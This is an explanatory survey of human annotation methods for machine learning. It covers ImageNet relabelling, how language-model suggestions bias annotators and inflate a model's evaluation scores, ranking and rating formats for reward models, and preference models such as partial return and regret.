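Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong vary. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites an earlier estimate of about 20% for the validation set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues relabelled the whole set for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) and estimated about 12%. They found several valid labels in 33.3% of pictures and none in 3.8%.

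These figures depend partly on what the annotators had to label. Volkov and colleagues first asked them to label every visible object. Annotators then zoomed in on objects a few dozen pixels wide, so the labels depended on how hard each person looked. The team changed the rule to ask only for objects that stand out at first sight. It also kept revising the class definitions, much as the people who sorted web pages changed their minds about the category boundary.

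On the new labels, accuracy rose by up to 1.2% for models trained on labelled pictures and by 5–6% for multimodal language models, which handle both pictures and text. Models trained on ImageNet's labels would be expected to gain less, because learning the old test's quirks had raised their scores on it. But the annotators could see model predictions as they worked, which Volkov and colleagues acknowledge may have influenced them.

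### A question about one point

Confirmation can work well when a question is unlikely to have several true answers. Benenson and Ferrari (2022), in *From colouring-in to pointillism*, used it for semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel of a picture. Annotators usually trace each object's outline, but here they were shown a marked point and answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to a question such as "Is the point on a pumpkin?"

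Annotators confirmed or rejected a model's first guess at the class of a point. If they rejected it, the next question about that point used the model's second guess. A point could receive more than one class, since a point on a button may also be on a shirt and a person.

Annotators took 0.8 seconds per answer on PASCAL, a collection with 20 classes, and 95% of their answers matched its existing labels. They took 1.1 seconds on Open Images, which is much more varied. When three people answered the same question, agreement was 98% on both collections. The Open Images labels included 16.1 million "no" answers and 4.2 million "yes" answers, so annotators weren't simply accepting whatever the model proposed. Two people answering at random in those proportions would agree about 67% of the time, compared with the 98% observed.

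The time saving is less certain. Benenson and Ferrari estimate that tracing the objects in a PASCAL picture takes 216 seconds, while labelling 50 points takes about 75 questions, or 60 seconds. The 60 seconds assumes that one person answers each question, but they asked two or three, which would bring the total to between 120 and 180 seconds.

In a separate test on PASCAL, a model trained on 50 points per picture reached about 96% of the performance of one trained on fully labelled pictures. The test used existing labels in place of human answers, so it shows that a few correct points can be enough but doesn't measure the effect of human errors.

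### Suggestions from language models

Themes in a conversation are harder to confirm than objects such as a pumpkin. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators to label excerpts from community discussions. The main experiment used 200 excerpts about COVID-19 and vaccines in New York, with 20 possible labels such as "Mistrust or Skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt in each version of the task.

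One group worked without suggestions. Another saw a list of labels from GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, under the heading "Suggested tags". A third saw the same list with a note that it came from AI. A fourth saw the suggested answers already highlighted. The researchers repeated the "Suggested tags" test with suggestions from Llama, a model made by Meta, and with a second set of discussions from Boston.

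Suggestions didn't save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per excerpt without them, 78 or 79 with a list and 66 with highlighted answers. The groups with suggestions also had to rate the suggestions' quality, which accounts for some of the extra time. These groups felt more confident and reported a better understanding of the task. Their failure rate on simple test questions didn't change significantly, so they probably weren't accepting suggestions without reading the excerpts.

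The labels changed a great deal, though. A majority of annotators gave about 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had proposed when they saw no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when they did. The share that all five annotators gave rose from 8% to 38% when the interface highlighted the answers. As with the group recommendations in structured labelling, showing everyone the same suggestion can raise agreement without making the labels more valid.

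The change could also affect what a researcher concludes about the community. Without suggestions, "Basing decisions on data" was the least common personal motive for getting vaccinated, with four excerpts. With a list of suggestions from GPT-4, it had 19 and tied for second.

### Scoring a model against its own suggestions

Schroeder and colleagues then treated the majority labels as the correct answers and scored GPT-4 against them. Its average F1 score was 0.47 against the labels from unassisted annotators and 0.79 against those from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79, although neither model had improved.

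Suppose model A agrees with unassisted annotators on a share *a* of the items, and people who see its suggestions give way on a share *u* of the rest. Its measured score becomes

$$a + (1 - a)u$$

If model A's suggestions match the labels people would choose unaided on 60 of 100 yes-or-no items, and people accept its suggestions on half of the other 40, the model scores 80 when tested against the resulting labels. If people accepted every suggestion, even a useless model would score 100.

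The same process can make a better model look worse. Suppose model B agrees with unassisted annotators on 70 items, and its errors are spread evenly. B matches 56 of the 80 items whose labels didn't change. Of the 20 whose labels changed to match A's, B previously matched 14 and now matches only the other 6. B's score falls to 62, and A appears to be 18 points better than B instead of 10 points worse.

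Checking the labels with a second language model might not reveal this. Llama's labels scored 0.62 when GPT-4's were treated as correct, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with unassisted people.

Some of the changes may have been improvements, since an annotator choosing among 20 labels can easily overlook one. These themes have no independent set of correct labels, so the experiment can't show whether the suggestions usefully reminded annotators or unduly influenced them. A researcher who relies on the assisted labels has to assume that the model applies "Basing decisions on data" more accurately than the annotators do.

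### When the answer can be checked

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 annotators to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports, a task with known answers. Each annotator saw ten tables, each with a figure "according to the AI" and the question "Is this correct?" The researchers wrote the suggested figures themselves to control the errors.

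They randomly varied three things, which made eight groups. Some annotators who rejected a figure had to enter the right one, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions an annotator saw were either all right or all wrong. Half the annotators could earn a bonus for finishing in the most accurate 10%.

Annotators rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, when they had to enter a replacement, so the effect on accuracy was small at most. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, but the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for other factors. Neither the bonus nor the first three suggestions had a clear effect.

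The accuracy figures cover the last seven tables, four of which had wrong suggestions. Someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57%, so 66% to 68% isn't impressive. Annotators caught 82% of altered digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of errors that required applying the reporting rules, although every screen showed those rules, so an answer can be hard for annotators to check even when it has an official key.

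Annotators with a more favourable view of AI were less accurate because they let more errors through. The researchers measured attitudes beforehand for 1,230 of the annotators but couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about these people might explain the difference.

Everyone saw suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have done better without them. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which suggested labels reduced time and cost. They warn that researchers who reported good quality often measured it by agreement between annotators, which shared suggestions can inflate.

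Whether human review improves a machine's labels depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose reviewers correct 70% of the wrong suggestions but change 5% of the right ones to wrong labels. If 10% of the suggestions are wrong, 3% remain wrong after review and another 4.5% become wrong, so review lowers the error rate from 10% to 7.5%. If only 4% are wrong, review raises the error rate from 4% to 6%. On these assumptions, review helps only when the machine is wrong more than about 6.7% of the time.

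Suggestions can still help when they lead annotators to evidence. ImageNet originally labelled one snake "Saharan horned viper", but the new label is "sidewinder", a species that looks almost identical. Volkov and colleagues confirmed the correction by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) report in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* that showing annotators a model's 20 most likely classes also prevented many of the omissions found in the original labels.

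### Keeping an unassisted answer

Telling annotators that a suggestion comes from AI seems to offer little protection. In Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, most annotators still adopted more than 80% of GPT-4's suggestions when the screen disclosed their source. The bonus offered by Beck and colleagues didn't help either. Based on their result on replacements, it may help to make accepting a suggestion as much work as rejecting it, for example by asking annotators to mark the relevant table cell in both cases, but they didn't test this.

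An interface can also ask for a label before it shows the suggestion. This records the annotator's unaided judgement and how often the suggestion changes it, but the suggestion can't speed up the first answer. Kisel and colleagues tried something similar on ImageNet. After annotators had relabelled pictures from 625 classes, the team returned to cases where OpenAI's GPT-4o disagreed with them. The annotators saw GPT-4o's answer alongside another model's prediction, the original label and their own earlier label, without being told which was which. In about half of these difficult cases, they adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to theirs.

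Hiding the sources prevents annotators from deferring to the AI or defending their own earlier answer. But this wasn't a reliable test of labelling first, because the annotators had already seen another model's predictions in the first round. Reviewing only the disagreements also favours GPT-4o if the revised labels are later used to score it. A change can turn one of its errors into a correct answer but can't do the reverse, and any mistake it shares with the annotators goes unreviewed. Reviewing a random sample of the pictures on which GPT-4o and the annotators agreed would help estimate how many shared mistakes remain.

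A simpler safeguard for evaluation is to collect the test labels from people who never see the model's suggestions, as Schroeder and colleagues did with their first group. The team can still use suggestions when labelling the training data, but a model trained on those labels may learn to label as the first model did. An unassisted test set would at least let the team measure how far this differs from the way people label on their own.

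## Rating, ranking and editing the outputs of generative models

Developers have no answer key for checking labels on chatbot answers, so they ask annotators to judge the answers' quality. Annotators can score, compare, rank or correct the answers, and each method produces a different training target.

### Thirty-six pairs from one ranking

InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022, is the best-known early example of a language model trained using human rankings. Annotators saw one prompt at a time, with four to nine answers, and ranked the answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons, and OpenAI trained the reward model on these using the Bradley-Terry model.

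Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, but the annotator doesn't decide each one separately. Someone who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C, perhaps without comparing the two. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, whereas 36 independent choices would have about 69 billion possible results.

Treating the pairs as separate examples also caused a practical problem. Each of the nine answers appears in eight pairs. If the developers had shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the reward model could have adjusted itself to the same answer eight times in one pass through the data. OpenAI found that a single pass was then enough to cause overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does worse on new ones. It therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt together. The model scores each answer once and makes one adjustment based on the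 average loss over the pairs:

$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \ln \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Here $K$ is the number of answers, $r$ is an answer's score and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Taking the average prevents a ranking of nine answers, which gives 36 pairs, from counting six times as much as a ranking of four, which gives six. It also reduces computation, because the model processes nine answers instead of 36 pairs. One misplaced answer can still reverse as many as eight of the 36 pairs.

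### A ranking as a series of choices

The Plackett-Luce model describes a ranking without splitting it into pairs. It assumes that the annotator chooses the best answer from the whole set, then the best of those that remain, and so on until one is left. The chance of a complete ranking is the product of the chances of these choices:

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{i=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j=i}^{K} e^{r_j}}$$

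where $r_1$ is the score of the answer ranked first, $r_2$ the score of the next, and so on. Suppose a reward model gives three answers scores of 2, 1 and 0. The chance that an annotator picks the top-scoring answer first is 67%, and the chance of then choosing the middle one over the last is 73%. The chance of the whole ranking is 49%, and the loss is −ln 0.49, or about 0.72. With only two answers, the formula becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

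If three answers have equal scores, the Plackett-Luce model gives each of the six possible rankings a probability of one in six. Treating the three pairwise comparisons as independent and multiplying their probabilities gives each ranking only one in eight. The remaining quarter of the probability goes to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which can't occur in a ranking.

The Plackett-Luce model assumes that the odds of choosing one answer over another stay the same whatever else is in the set. This can fail when a language model produces near-copies. Suppose half the annotators want a poem and half want prose, and the set contains one poem and two almost identical pieces of prose. Every pair splits evenly, so all three answers should have the same score. Plackett-Luce then predicts that a third of annotators will rank the poem first, but half will. The model also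 treats a ranking as a series of choices from best to worst, but annotators don't always work in that order. Some of the neurologists who sorted patient videos placed the clearest cases at both ends before the ones in the middle.

### The same answers, rated and compared

If ratings and comparisons measured the same preference, a developer could derive each comparison from which answer had the higher rating. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* on 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small language model.

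One group of 13 crowd workers rated each answer individually on a scale from 1 to 7. Another 13 saw the answers in pairs and chose the better one or marked them as equal. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format, turned the ratings into comparisons and checked whether these matched the second group's choices.

| Result for a pair | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---:|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
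| Tie in both formats | 13.3% |
| Winner in one format, tie in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

The formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs. Given how often each format produced each result, about 33% would have matched by chance, so kappa is about 0.11. Most of the disagreements involved a tie in one format. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one about two-thirds of the time.

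Some of this disagreement comes from using different people. Bansal and colleagues measured how often one person's comparison matched the majority of three others. Agreement was 62.7%, counting half a match when only one side was a tie. By the same rule, agreement between ratings and comparisons would be 63.1%. The second figure combines more people's answers, which should reduce noise and raise agreement, so the format may still have had some effect. To measure that effect, the researchers would need to repeat one format with a new group of the same size and see how much the results changed.

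Longer answers didn't win more often, so a preference for length doesn't explain the mismatch between ratings and comparisons. The answers were closer in quality when the two formats disagreed. Where both formats gave a winner, the average gap in ratings was 1.28 points for pairs with opposite winners and 1.58 for pairs with the same winner. People who compared the answers were also more divided over the pairs on which the formats disagreed.

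To find differences in what people valued, the researchers asked separate groups to explain their ratings and comparisons for 50 pairs of answers. One prompt asked for a fill-in-the-blank question about two people, with strict rules on length and wording. Neither answer followed the rules. Raters gave one an average score and the other a very low score because it broke more of them. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the low-rated one, partly because it was more interesting. Rating may draw attention to the instructions, and comparison to the differences between answers, but a few examples can't establish this. According to the paper's abstract, raters also favour dense answers, but in this example they gave the denser answer the lower score.

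### Testing a model in its own format

The mismatch also affected which model appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, using labels from the language model GPT-3.5 because they had too few human ones. The comparison loss couldn't use ties, which made up 47% of GPT-3.5's comparisons. For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against those of an older OpenAI model, with a tie counting as half a win.

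When people compared answers, Alpaca's unselected answers won 33.9% of the time. Selection by the ratings model raised this to 39.2%, and selection by the comparison model to 45.1%. When people rated answers instead, the ratings model raised the win rate by 5.0 points and the comparison model by 4.3. With 553 instructions, each win rate has a standard error of up to about two points, so this 0.7-point difference could easily be chance. There is better evidence that the comparison model has a large advantage when people compare answers, and that this advantage disappears when they rate them.

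The reward models had differed in their loss functions as well as their labels, so the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both models with the same comparison loss. GPT-3.5 judged the results. When it judged by comparison, the model trained on comparisons won 47.3% of the time and the model trained on converted ratings won 45%. When it judged by rating, they won 42% and 46%, respectively. The format of GPT-3.5's judgments therefore seems to matter even when the loss function is the same.

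Kern and colleagues had found no such advantage when they tested hate speech detection models on labels collected with the same screen layout as the models' training labels. If the effect is real for chatbots, a developer who both trains and evaluates a model with comparisons could overestimate how much users will like it, because users normally see one answer at a time, which is closer to rating than to comparing.

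### Using ratings and comparisons together

Ratings and comparisons matched much more closely in Wang and colleagues' data, where the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the preference between them. Their annotators gave both judgements in the same task, and someone who has just rated one answer 4 and the other 2 is unlikely to prefer the second. Asking for both together may help people think more carefully, or it may just encourage them to be consistent.

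Wang and colleagues' best rating model and best comparison model scored almost equally on RewardBench. A model they trained on ratings first and then on comparisons scored 93.7, 0.7 points higher than the better of the two. This is a small gain on one benchmark, but it fits their finding that people often preferred one of two answers with equal ratings.

A model trained on ratings predicts scores between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. The study's best model trained on comparisons gave scores from −33.5 to about 2.7 with no fixed meaning, so the rating model is more useful to a developer who wants to remove bad answers from a dataset.

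Using preference strength made no measurable difference when the team trained chatbots directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. On Arena Hard, a test in which another language model judges answers to difficult prompts, the chatbots scored 52.8 with plain comparisons, 52.6 with strength as a required margin and 52.9 with strength as a weight. Each score has an uncertainty of about three points. The original model scored 55.7. Information that improves a reward model on a benchmark may therefore make no visible difference to a chatbot.

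In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe SearchLLM, which writes answers for the search page of the Chinese social platform RedNote. Annotators see the user's query, the candidate answers and the source material. They first score each answer alone on basic requirements such as factual support, safety and format, and then compare the answers side by side. The scores produce pass-or-fail labels for the basic requirements, while the comparisons produce preference pairs for more subjective qualities. Two false answers can therefore both fail, even if the annotator prefers one of them.

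The team also had two groups of annotators score answers, one that could see the automatic evaluator's reasoning and one that could not. The second group's scores provide a record of unassisted judgement. Senior experts reviewed the cases where the groups disagreed.

Keeping the judgements separate helps only if the training formula respects the separation. SearchLLM's formula multiplies a score for user-facing quality by a combined score for the basic requirements. With $m$ requirements, each scored $s_i$ from 0 to 1, the combined score is

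$$B = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/m}$$

The system lists nine basic requirements. If all nine enter the formula equally, an answer that completely fails one and passes the rest has a combined score of about 0.60. With a quality score of 0.9, its reward is 0.54, more than that of an answer that meets every requirement but has a quality score of 0.5. In a test on live users, SearchLLM slightly increased the share who stayed on an answer for more than five seconds and reduced repeat searches. Those results reflect the whole system, so they don't show whether scoring before comparing produced better labels.

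### What a tie passes to the loss

Suppose an annotator finds answer A barely better than answer B, and the reward model currently scores A one point higher. The plain comparison loss is −ln σ(1), or about 0.31. Its effect on training depends on how quickly it would fall if A's lead grew, a rate the table lists as the push. A positive push widens A's lead and a negative one narrows it.

| What the interface records and how training uses it | Loss | Push |
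|---|---:|---:|
| Forced choice: A | 0.31 | +0.27 |
| Tie, with the pair left out | 0 | 0 |
| Tie, treated as half a win for each | 0.81 | −0.23 |
| Four-point scale: "A better", weight 1 | 0.31 | +0.27 |
| Four-point scale: "A much better", weight 2 | 0.63 | +0.54 |
| Four-point scale: "A much better", margin 2 | 1.31 | +0.73 |

A forced choice between answers A and B has the same effect on the model whether A is barely better or much better. If the interface offers a tie, the annotator may well choose it, but the model learns nothing from the pair if it is left out of training. OpenAI dropped ties when it trained InstructGPT's reward model, and Bansal and colleagues also dropped them in their work. Counting a tie as half a win for each answer keeps the information that the two are about equally good and pulls their scores together.

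A four-point scale without a neutral option separates strong preferences from weak ones, but it can't separate a weak preference from none. Forced choices from a large group can still reveal a tie if people who see no difference choose at random. If the model gives one answer a 73% chance of being preferred, half of those choices push the gap between the two answers' scores up by 0.27 and half push it down by 0.73. The average is −0.23, the same as if each tie were counted as half a win. But if they all pick the longer answer, the model learns to score longer answers higher.

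*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2026) used this kind of four-point scale. Twenty people each judged the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens that language models had generated. The researchers left out a neutral option because they wanted every answer to show which screen the person preferred and how strongly. On average, any two people chose the same screen 62% of the time, with a kappa of 0.25. When the strength also had to match, agreement fell to 39% and kappa to 0.11.

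People's stated strength of preference was informative, since strong choices matched the majority 78% of the time and weak ones 67%. But people used the scale very differently. One person chose a "much better" option for 0.17% of pairs and another for 93.67%. If a training loss gave those answers double weight, the second person's judgements would count almost twice as much as the first's, merely because of how they used the words. Comparing outputs removes the effect of some people rating more generously or strictly than others, but asking for strength of preference brings some of it back.

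Adjusting each person's weights to the same average would fix this, but it would also erase any real difference in how strongly people feel. Peng and colleagues kept each annotator's choices separate instead of averaging them, and modelled a new user as a mixture of earlier ones, based on eight comparisons. In a test with 12 new users, people preferred the screens this method selected to those chosen by the alternatives. The low agreement reflected differences in taste that the system could use, though a developer who wanted one standard for everyone might treat it as noise.

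### Splitting answers into claims

All these formats require the annotator to read the answers, and it is easy to miss a difference between two long texts. Annotators using *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) still choose the better answer, but the interface splits each answer into separate claims, marks how relevant each claim is to the conversation and links similar claims across the two answers. If both answers to a medical question recommend rest but only one mentions a drug interaction, the annotator can see that the advice about rest matches and concentrate on the drug interaction.

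In a crowd study with 160 participants, the interface improved accuracy by an average of 5% and added 18 seconds to each judgement. A separate technical evaluation suggested that splitting answers helps most when annotators are uncertain. Accuracy depends on having a reference answer for each pair, and a reference answer for which item is "better" is less reliable than one for a physical measurement.

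Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on how long an ordinary judgement takes, because a developer could spend the same time on more annotators. Suppose the interface raises accuracy from 70% to 75%. To identify the better answer with a given confidence, the number of independent judgements needed is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{(p - 0.5)^2}$$

where $p$ is the accuracy of one judgement. This is 5.25 at 70% and 3 at 75%, so the ordinary interface needs about 1.75 times as many judgements. An extra 18 seconds is then worth paying if an ordinary judgement takes longer than 24 seconds. For short answers, hiring more people would be cheaper.

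The claim view could be more useful than this calculation suggests if it draws attention to a false claim in the fourth paragraph that every annotator would otherwise overlook. It could also lead annotators to make the same mistakes. A list of claims doesn't show whether an explanation flows well or an apology sounds sincere, and annotators who rely on it may give those qualities less weight. If the software drops a qualification from a claim, everyone who relies on the list will miss it.

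### Comments, sketches and direct edits

A professional designer can do more than reject a bad screen. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 designers at a large technology company, with between two and more than 30 years of experience, gave feedback on web pages that a language model had written as code. Each designer used four feedback interfaces in random order, spending ten and a half minutes on each.

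In the ranking interface, the designer chose the better of two pages. In the commenting interface, the designer typed a list of criticisms of one page. The sketching interface let them draw boxes or points on the page and attach a comment to each. For direct edits, they opened the page in Sketch, a commercial design program, changed it and uploaded the result.

The researchers converted all the feedback into pairs of pages, with one page labelled as better than the other. Rankings were already in this form. For comments, a language model rewrote the page's code to follow the designer's criticisms, and the researchers labelled the rewritten page as better than the original. They treated sketches the same way, but also gave the language model the piece of code that best matched each marked area. For edits, they labelled the edited page as better than the original.

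Suppose the total on a checkout page is hard to find. The comment "make the total more prominent" leaves the language model to locate the total and choose how to change it. A box around the total identifies the right element. A designer who edits the page can enlarge or move the total and see whether the result works.

Six members of the research team then chose the better design in a sample of the pairs without knowing which page the label favoured, making 695 judgements in total. The researchers also trained a reward model on each kind of feedback, used it to fine-tune the page-writing model, and had the same six people compare the results.

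| Feedback | Annotations | Minutes per annotation | Agreement with the six researchers | Trained model compared with the original |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 0.21 | 49.2% | slightly worse |
| Comments | 152 | 1.45 | 57.3% | little change |
| Sketches | 181 | 1.22 | 63.6% | best of the four |
| Direct edits | 64 | 3.45 | 76.1% | better |

The designers spent the same total time on every format, so this comparison accounts for how long each format takes, which a comparison of equal numbers would not. The 181 sketches were more useful than over a thousand rankings. Wu and colleagues suggest that sketches beat edits because there were nearly three times as many of them, which made up for their lower agreement. They also used the sketch-based reward model to train two other language models, and both improved. The better of the two won more comparisons than OpenAI's GPT-5, then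 a leading general-purpose model.

### Why edited pages are easier to agree on

The researchers judged different pairs for each format, so the four agreement rates don't show that people rank pages unreliably. The model wrote 32 pages for each description, and the ranking pairs came from the eight with the highest automatic scores, so the obviously bad pages had already been removed. The direct-edit pairs set a page against a version that a professional had spent more than three minutes improving. The researchers judged these pairs by comparison too and agreed with the designers 76% of the time, so comparison gave fairly consistent results when one page was a deliberate improvement on the other.

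The wording of the question may also have lowered agreement on rankings. If both pages were poor, the instructions in the interface were for designers to choose the better starting point for repairs, whereas the researchers chose the better design. A page with a sound layout and ugly colours might be the better starting point but the worse design. For a fairer test, a second group of designers could rank the original and edited pages, so that both formats are tested on the same candidates.

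The same six researchers assessed the labels and the trained models. Their choices matched the designers' rankings no better than chance, so there was no particular reason to expect them to prefer a model that had learned those rankings perfectly. The rankings may have been mostly noise, or the designers may have cared about things the researchers didn't. Having outside designers judge the models would help to distinguish between these explanations. The test also included only about 27 comparisons for each pair of models, so its evidence that sketches and edits work better than rankings is stronger than its evidence about which of the two works better.

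Editing lets people supply solutions that the model doesn't produce, which even better ranking can't do. If every page the model generates hides the total, no ranking of those pages will include a good solution. Two designers can also fix the total in different ways without contradicting each other, because each pair of original and edited pages records an improvement on the same bad page. If they ranked pages instead, their different tastes might produce opposite labels.

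In this project, though, the designers' edits trained only the reward model, which then scored new pages from the page-writing model. For each description, the highest-scoring page became the preferred example and a random one the rejected example. The edits could therefore influence which of its own pages the page-writing model learned from, but that model never trained on the edited pages themselves. Training on them might use more of the designers' work, though the researchers would first have to turn each edited design back into code.

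Comments and sketches take less time than edits partly because a language model does the repair, and it doesn't always succeed. The researchers preferred the original page in 36% of the sketch pairs and 43% of the comment pairs, yet the rewrite was labelled as better in every pair. A reward model could therefore also learn to recognise features typical of the language model's pages, such as larger headings. Showing the designer the original and the rewrite and asking which is better would take about 12 seconds at the speed of the ranking task, adding roughly a sixth to the time for a sketch. The designer could then reject failed repairs before they became training examples.

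## Asking which path is better: fitting answers to the learning algorithm

A comparison records which option an annotator chose but not the basis for the choice, so an algorithm that learns from comparisons has to assume one. For chatbot answers, the usual assumption is that people tend to choose the answer with the higher score. Choosing an assumption is harder for a vehicle that acts over many steps, because someone comparing two short drives might judge what each vehicle gained along the way or how well placed it was at the end. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a designer can get people to answer the way the algorithm assumes.

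The annotators compared short paths of a delivery van on a grid. The van lost 1 point for each move, or 2 on brick. It gained 1 point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination, and lost 1 for a roadblock and 50 for hitting a sheep. Annotators learned these rewards beforehand and practised by driving the van. They then saw pairs of paths, mostly three moves long, and chose one, marked the two as the same or answered "can't tell". The researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the data. The algorithm had to work out the rewards from the answers alone. The researchers knew the true rewards, so they could check its results.

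### Three ways to judge a path

The most common preference model assumes that people compare partial return, the sum of the rewards that the van collects on the path. A second model uses regret, which measures how far the van's decisions fall short of the best ones available. A third uses the change in expected return, which counts the rewards on the path and how much the van's prospects have improved or worsened by the end of it. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the van can expect from position $s$ if it makes the best possible moves from there, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the total if it first makes move $a$. Then

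$$\text{partial return} = \sum_t r_t$$

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

$$\text{change in expected return} = \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}})$$

Each model applies the Bradley-Terry model's curve to the difference between the two paths' statistics. The regret model reverses the sign because lower regret is better.

Suppose the van starts five moves from the destination, so the most it can earn is 50 − 5 = 45. Path A goes three moves in the wrong direction and picks up two coins, each of which the van can collect only once. Path B goes three moves straight towards the destination and finds no coins.

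| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Partial return | −3 + 2 = −1 | −3 |
| Best possible reward after the path | 50 − 8 = 42 | 50 − 2 = 48 |
| Regret | 45 − (−1 + 42) = 4 | 45 − (−3 + 48) = 0 |

The partial return model gives path A an 88% chance of being preferred, while the regret model gives path B a 98% chance. If annotators choose B because it is the better decision, an algorithm that assumes partial return will wrongly learn that coins have a negative reward, since both paths have three moves and differ only in the coins.

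In this example, the change in expected return is −4 for path A and 0 for path B, which is regret with the sign reversed. The two measures always match in this way when every move has a certain result, but they can differ when results depend on chance. Suppose a van two moves from the destination can enter a free tunnel and come out, with equal probability, either one move or eleven moves away. Its best possible reward was 48 and becomes 49 or 39, so the change in expected return is +1 or −9. The regret is 4 in both cases, because the decision to enter the tunnel was equally poor. An annotator would prefer the tunnel with the lucky exit to a plain move towards the destination if they judged outcomes, but not if they judged decisions.

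### How people answer without guidance

The team's earlier work supported changing the algorithm instead. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people on the same van task and measured how well the partial return and regret models predicted them. The average loss was 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means that the partial return model typically gave the answer people chose a probability of about 54%, and the regret model about 57%, compared with 50% for guessing. Regret described the preferences better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

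Knox and colleagues also proved that regret-based answers are more informative in principle. With unlimited answers that follow the regret model, an algorithm can always find rewards that lead to the best behaviour, but with partial return it sometimes can't. Suppose each move earned the van 1 point instead of costing 1. Every three-move path would gain 6 points, so the differences between those paths, and therefore the partial-return answers, would stay the same. But the best behaviour would change, because the van could keep earning points by never arriving. To rule out these wrong rewards, the algorithm needs pairs in which one path ends early and the other doesn't.

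Perfectly consistent answers can cause another problem for partial return, because they show which path collected more reward but not how much more. Occasional disagreement helps the algorithm estimate the difference, as it does when researchers use Thurstone's law to place essays on a scale.

In tests on the human answers, the regret model needed less data than the partial return model to produce near-optimal driving, defined as more than 90% of the possible improvement over random moves. Both models succeeded when the training set was large, but the partial return model did worse than random driving until the researchers collected a second round of pairs specifically to help it.

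The main drawback of regret is the extra computation. Regret depends on the best possible future from each position, which depends on the rewards that the algorithm is trying to learn, so the algorithm must re-estimate that future whenever it adjusts the rewards. Knox and colleagues used an approximation for their small grid, but expected approximation to be harder in complex tasks. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise a good decision, which is less likely when they know little about the task.

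### Displaying the statistic

If people could learn to compare partial return, a designer could keep the simpler algorithm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues first tested whether people could be influenced at all. They showed 39 people each path's partial return and 43 people its regret, while a control group of 42 saw only the paths. All three groups answered the question "Which shows better behavior?" and nobody told them to use the numbers.

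Both displays moved answers significantly towards the intended model (*p* < 0.01). Answers matched partial return 75.3% of the time among people who saw it displayed and 48.6% of the time in the control group. For regret, the figures were 75.8% and 55.9%. A developer couldn't use this interface in practice, because calculating the displayed numbers requires the rewards that the algorithm is supposed to learn.

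The partial return algorithm also learned better rewards from the influenced answers, but the groups had judged different mixes of pairs. A second round of data collection added pairs in which only one path ended early, the kind that partial return needs. These made up 46% of the partial return group's answers and 21% of the control group's. The algorithm might therefore have done better with the partial return group's data even if the display had not changed anyone's answers.

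### Training people and changing the question

The next experiments used methods that don't require the true rewards while people are labelling. In one, ten people learned to calculate partial return, ten learned to calculate regret and ten received no training. The trainees worked through examples, practised on 18 pairs (12 with feedback) and learned which considerations to ignore. Each person then judged 50 pairs. All three groups judged the same 500 pairs, which removes the problem with the first experiment. Both kinds of training moved answers towards the model they taught (*p* < 0.01).

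However, the experiment tested training and a new question together. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", while people trained in partial return were asked which path had the highest "score so far". The regret group was asked about the "biggest possible final score". Some of the effect may have come from the new questions, which specified what to compare.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new groups of ten on the van and tested them on a spaceship task with different rewards. Training in partial return still changed people's answers (*p* < 0.01), but training in regret did not. The researchers suspect that learning regret and then a second task was too tiring. On a seven-point scale from very easy to very difficult, the regret group rated staying focused at 2.4 and the partial return group at 1.2. The difference is significant, but 2.4 is near the easy end, so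 fatigue is at best a partial explanation. The control group's answers already matched regret 73% of the time, which also left less room for improvement.

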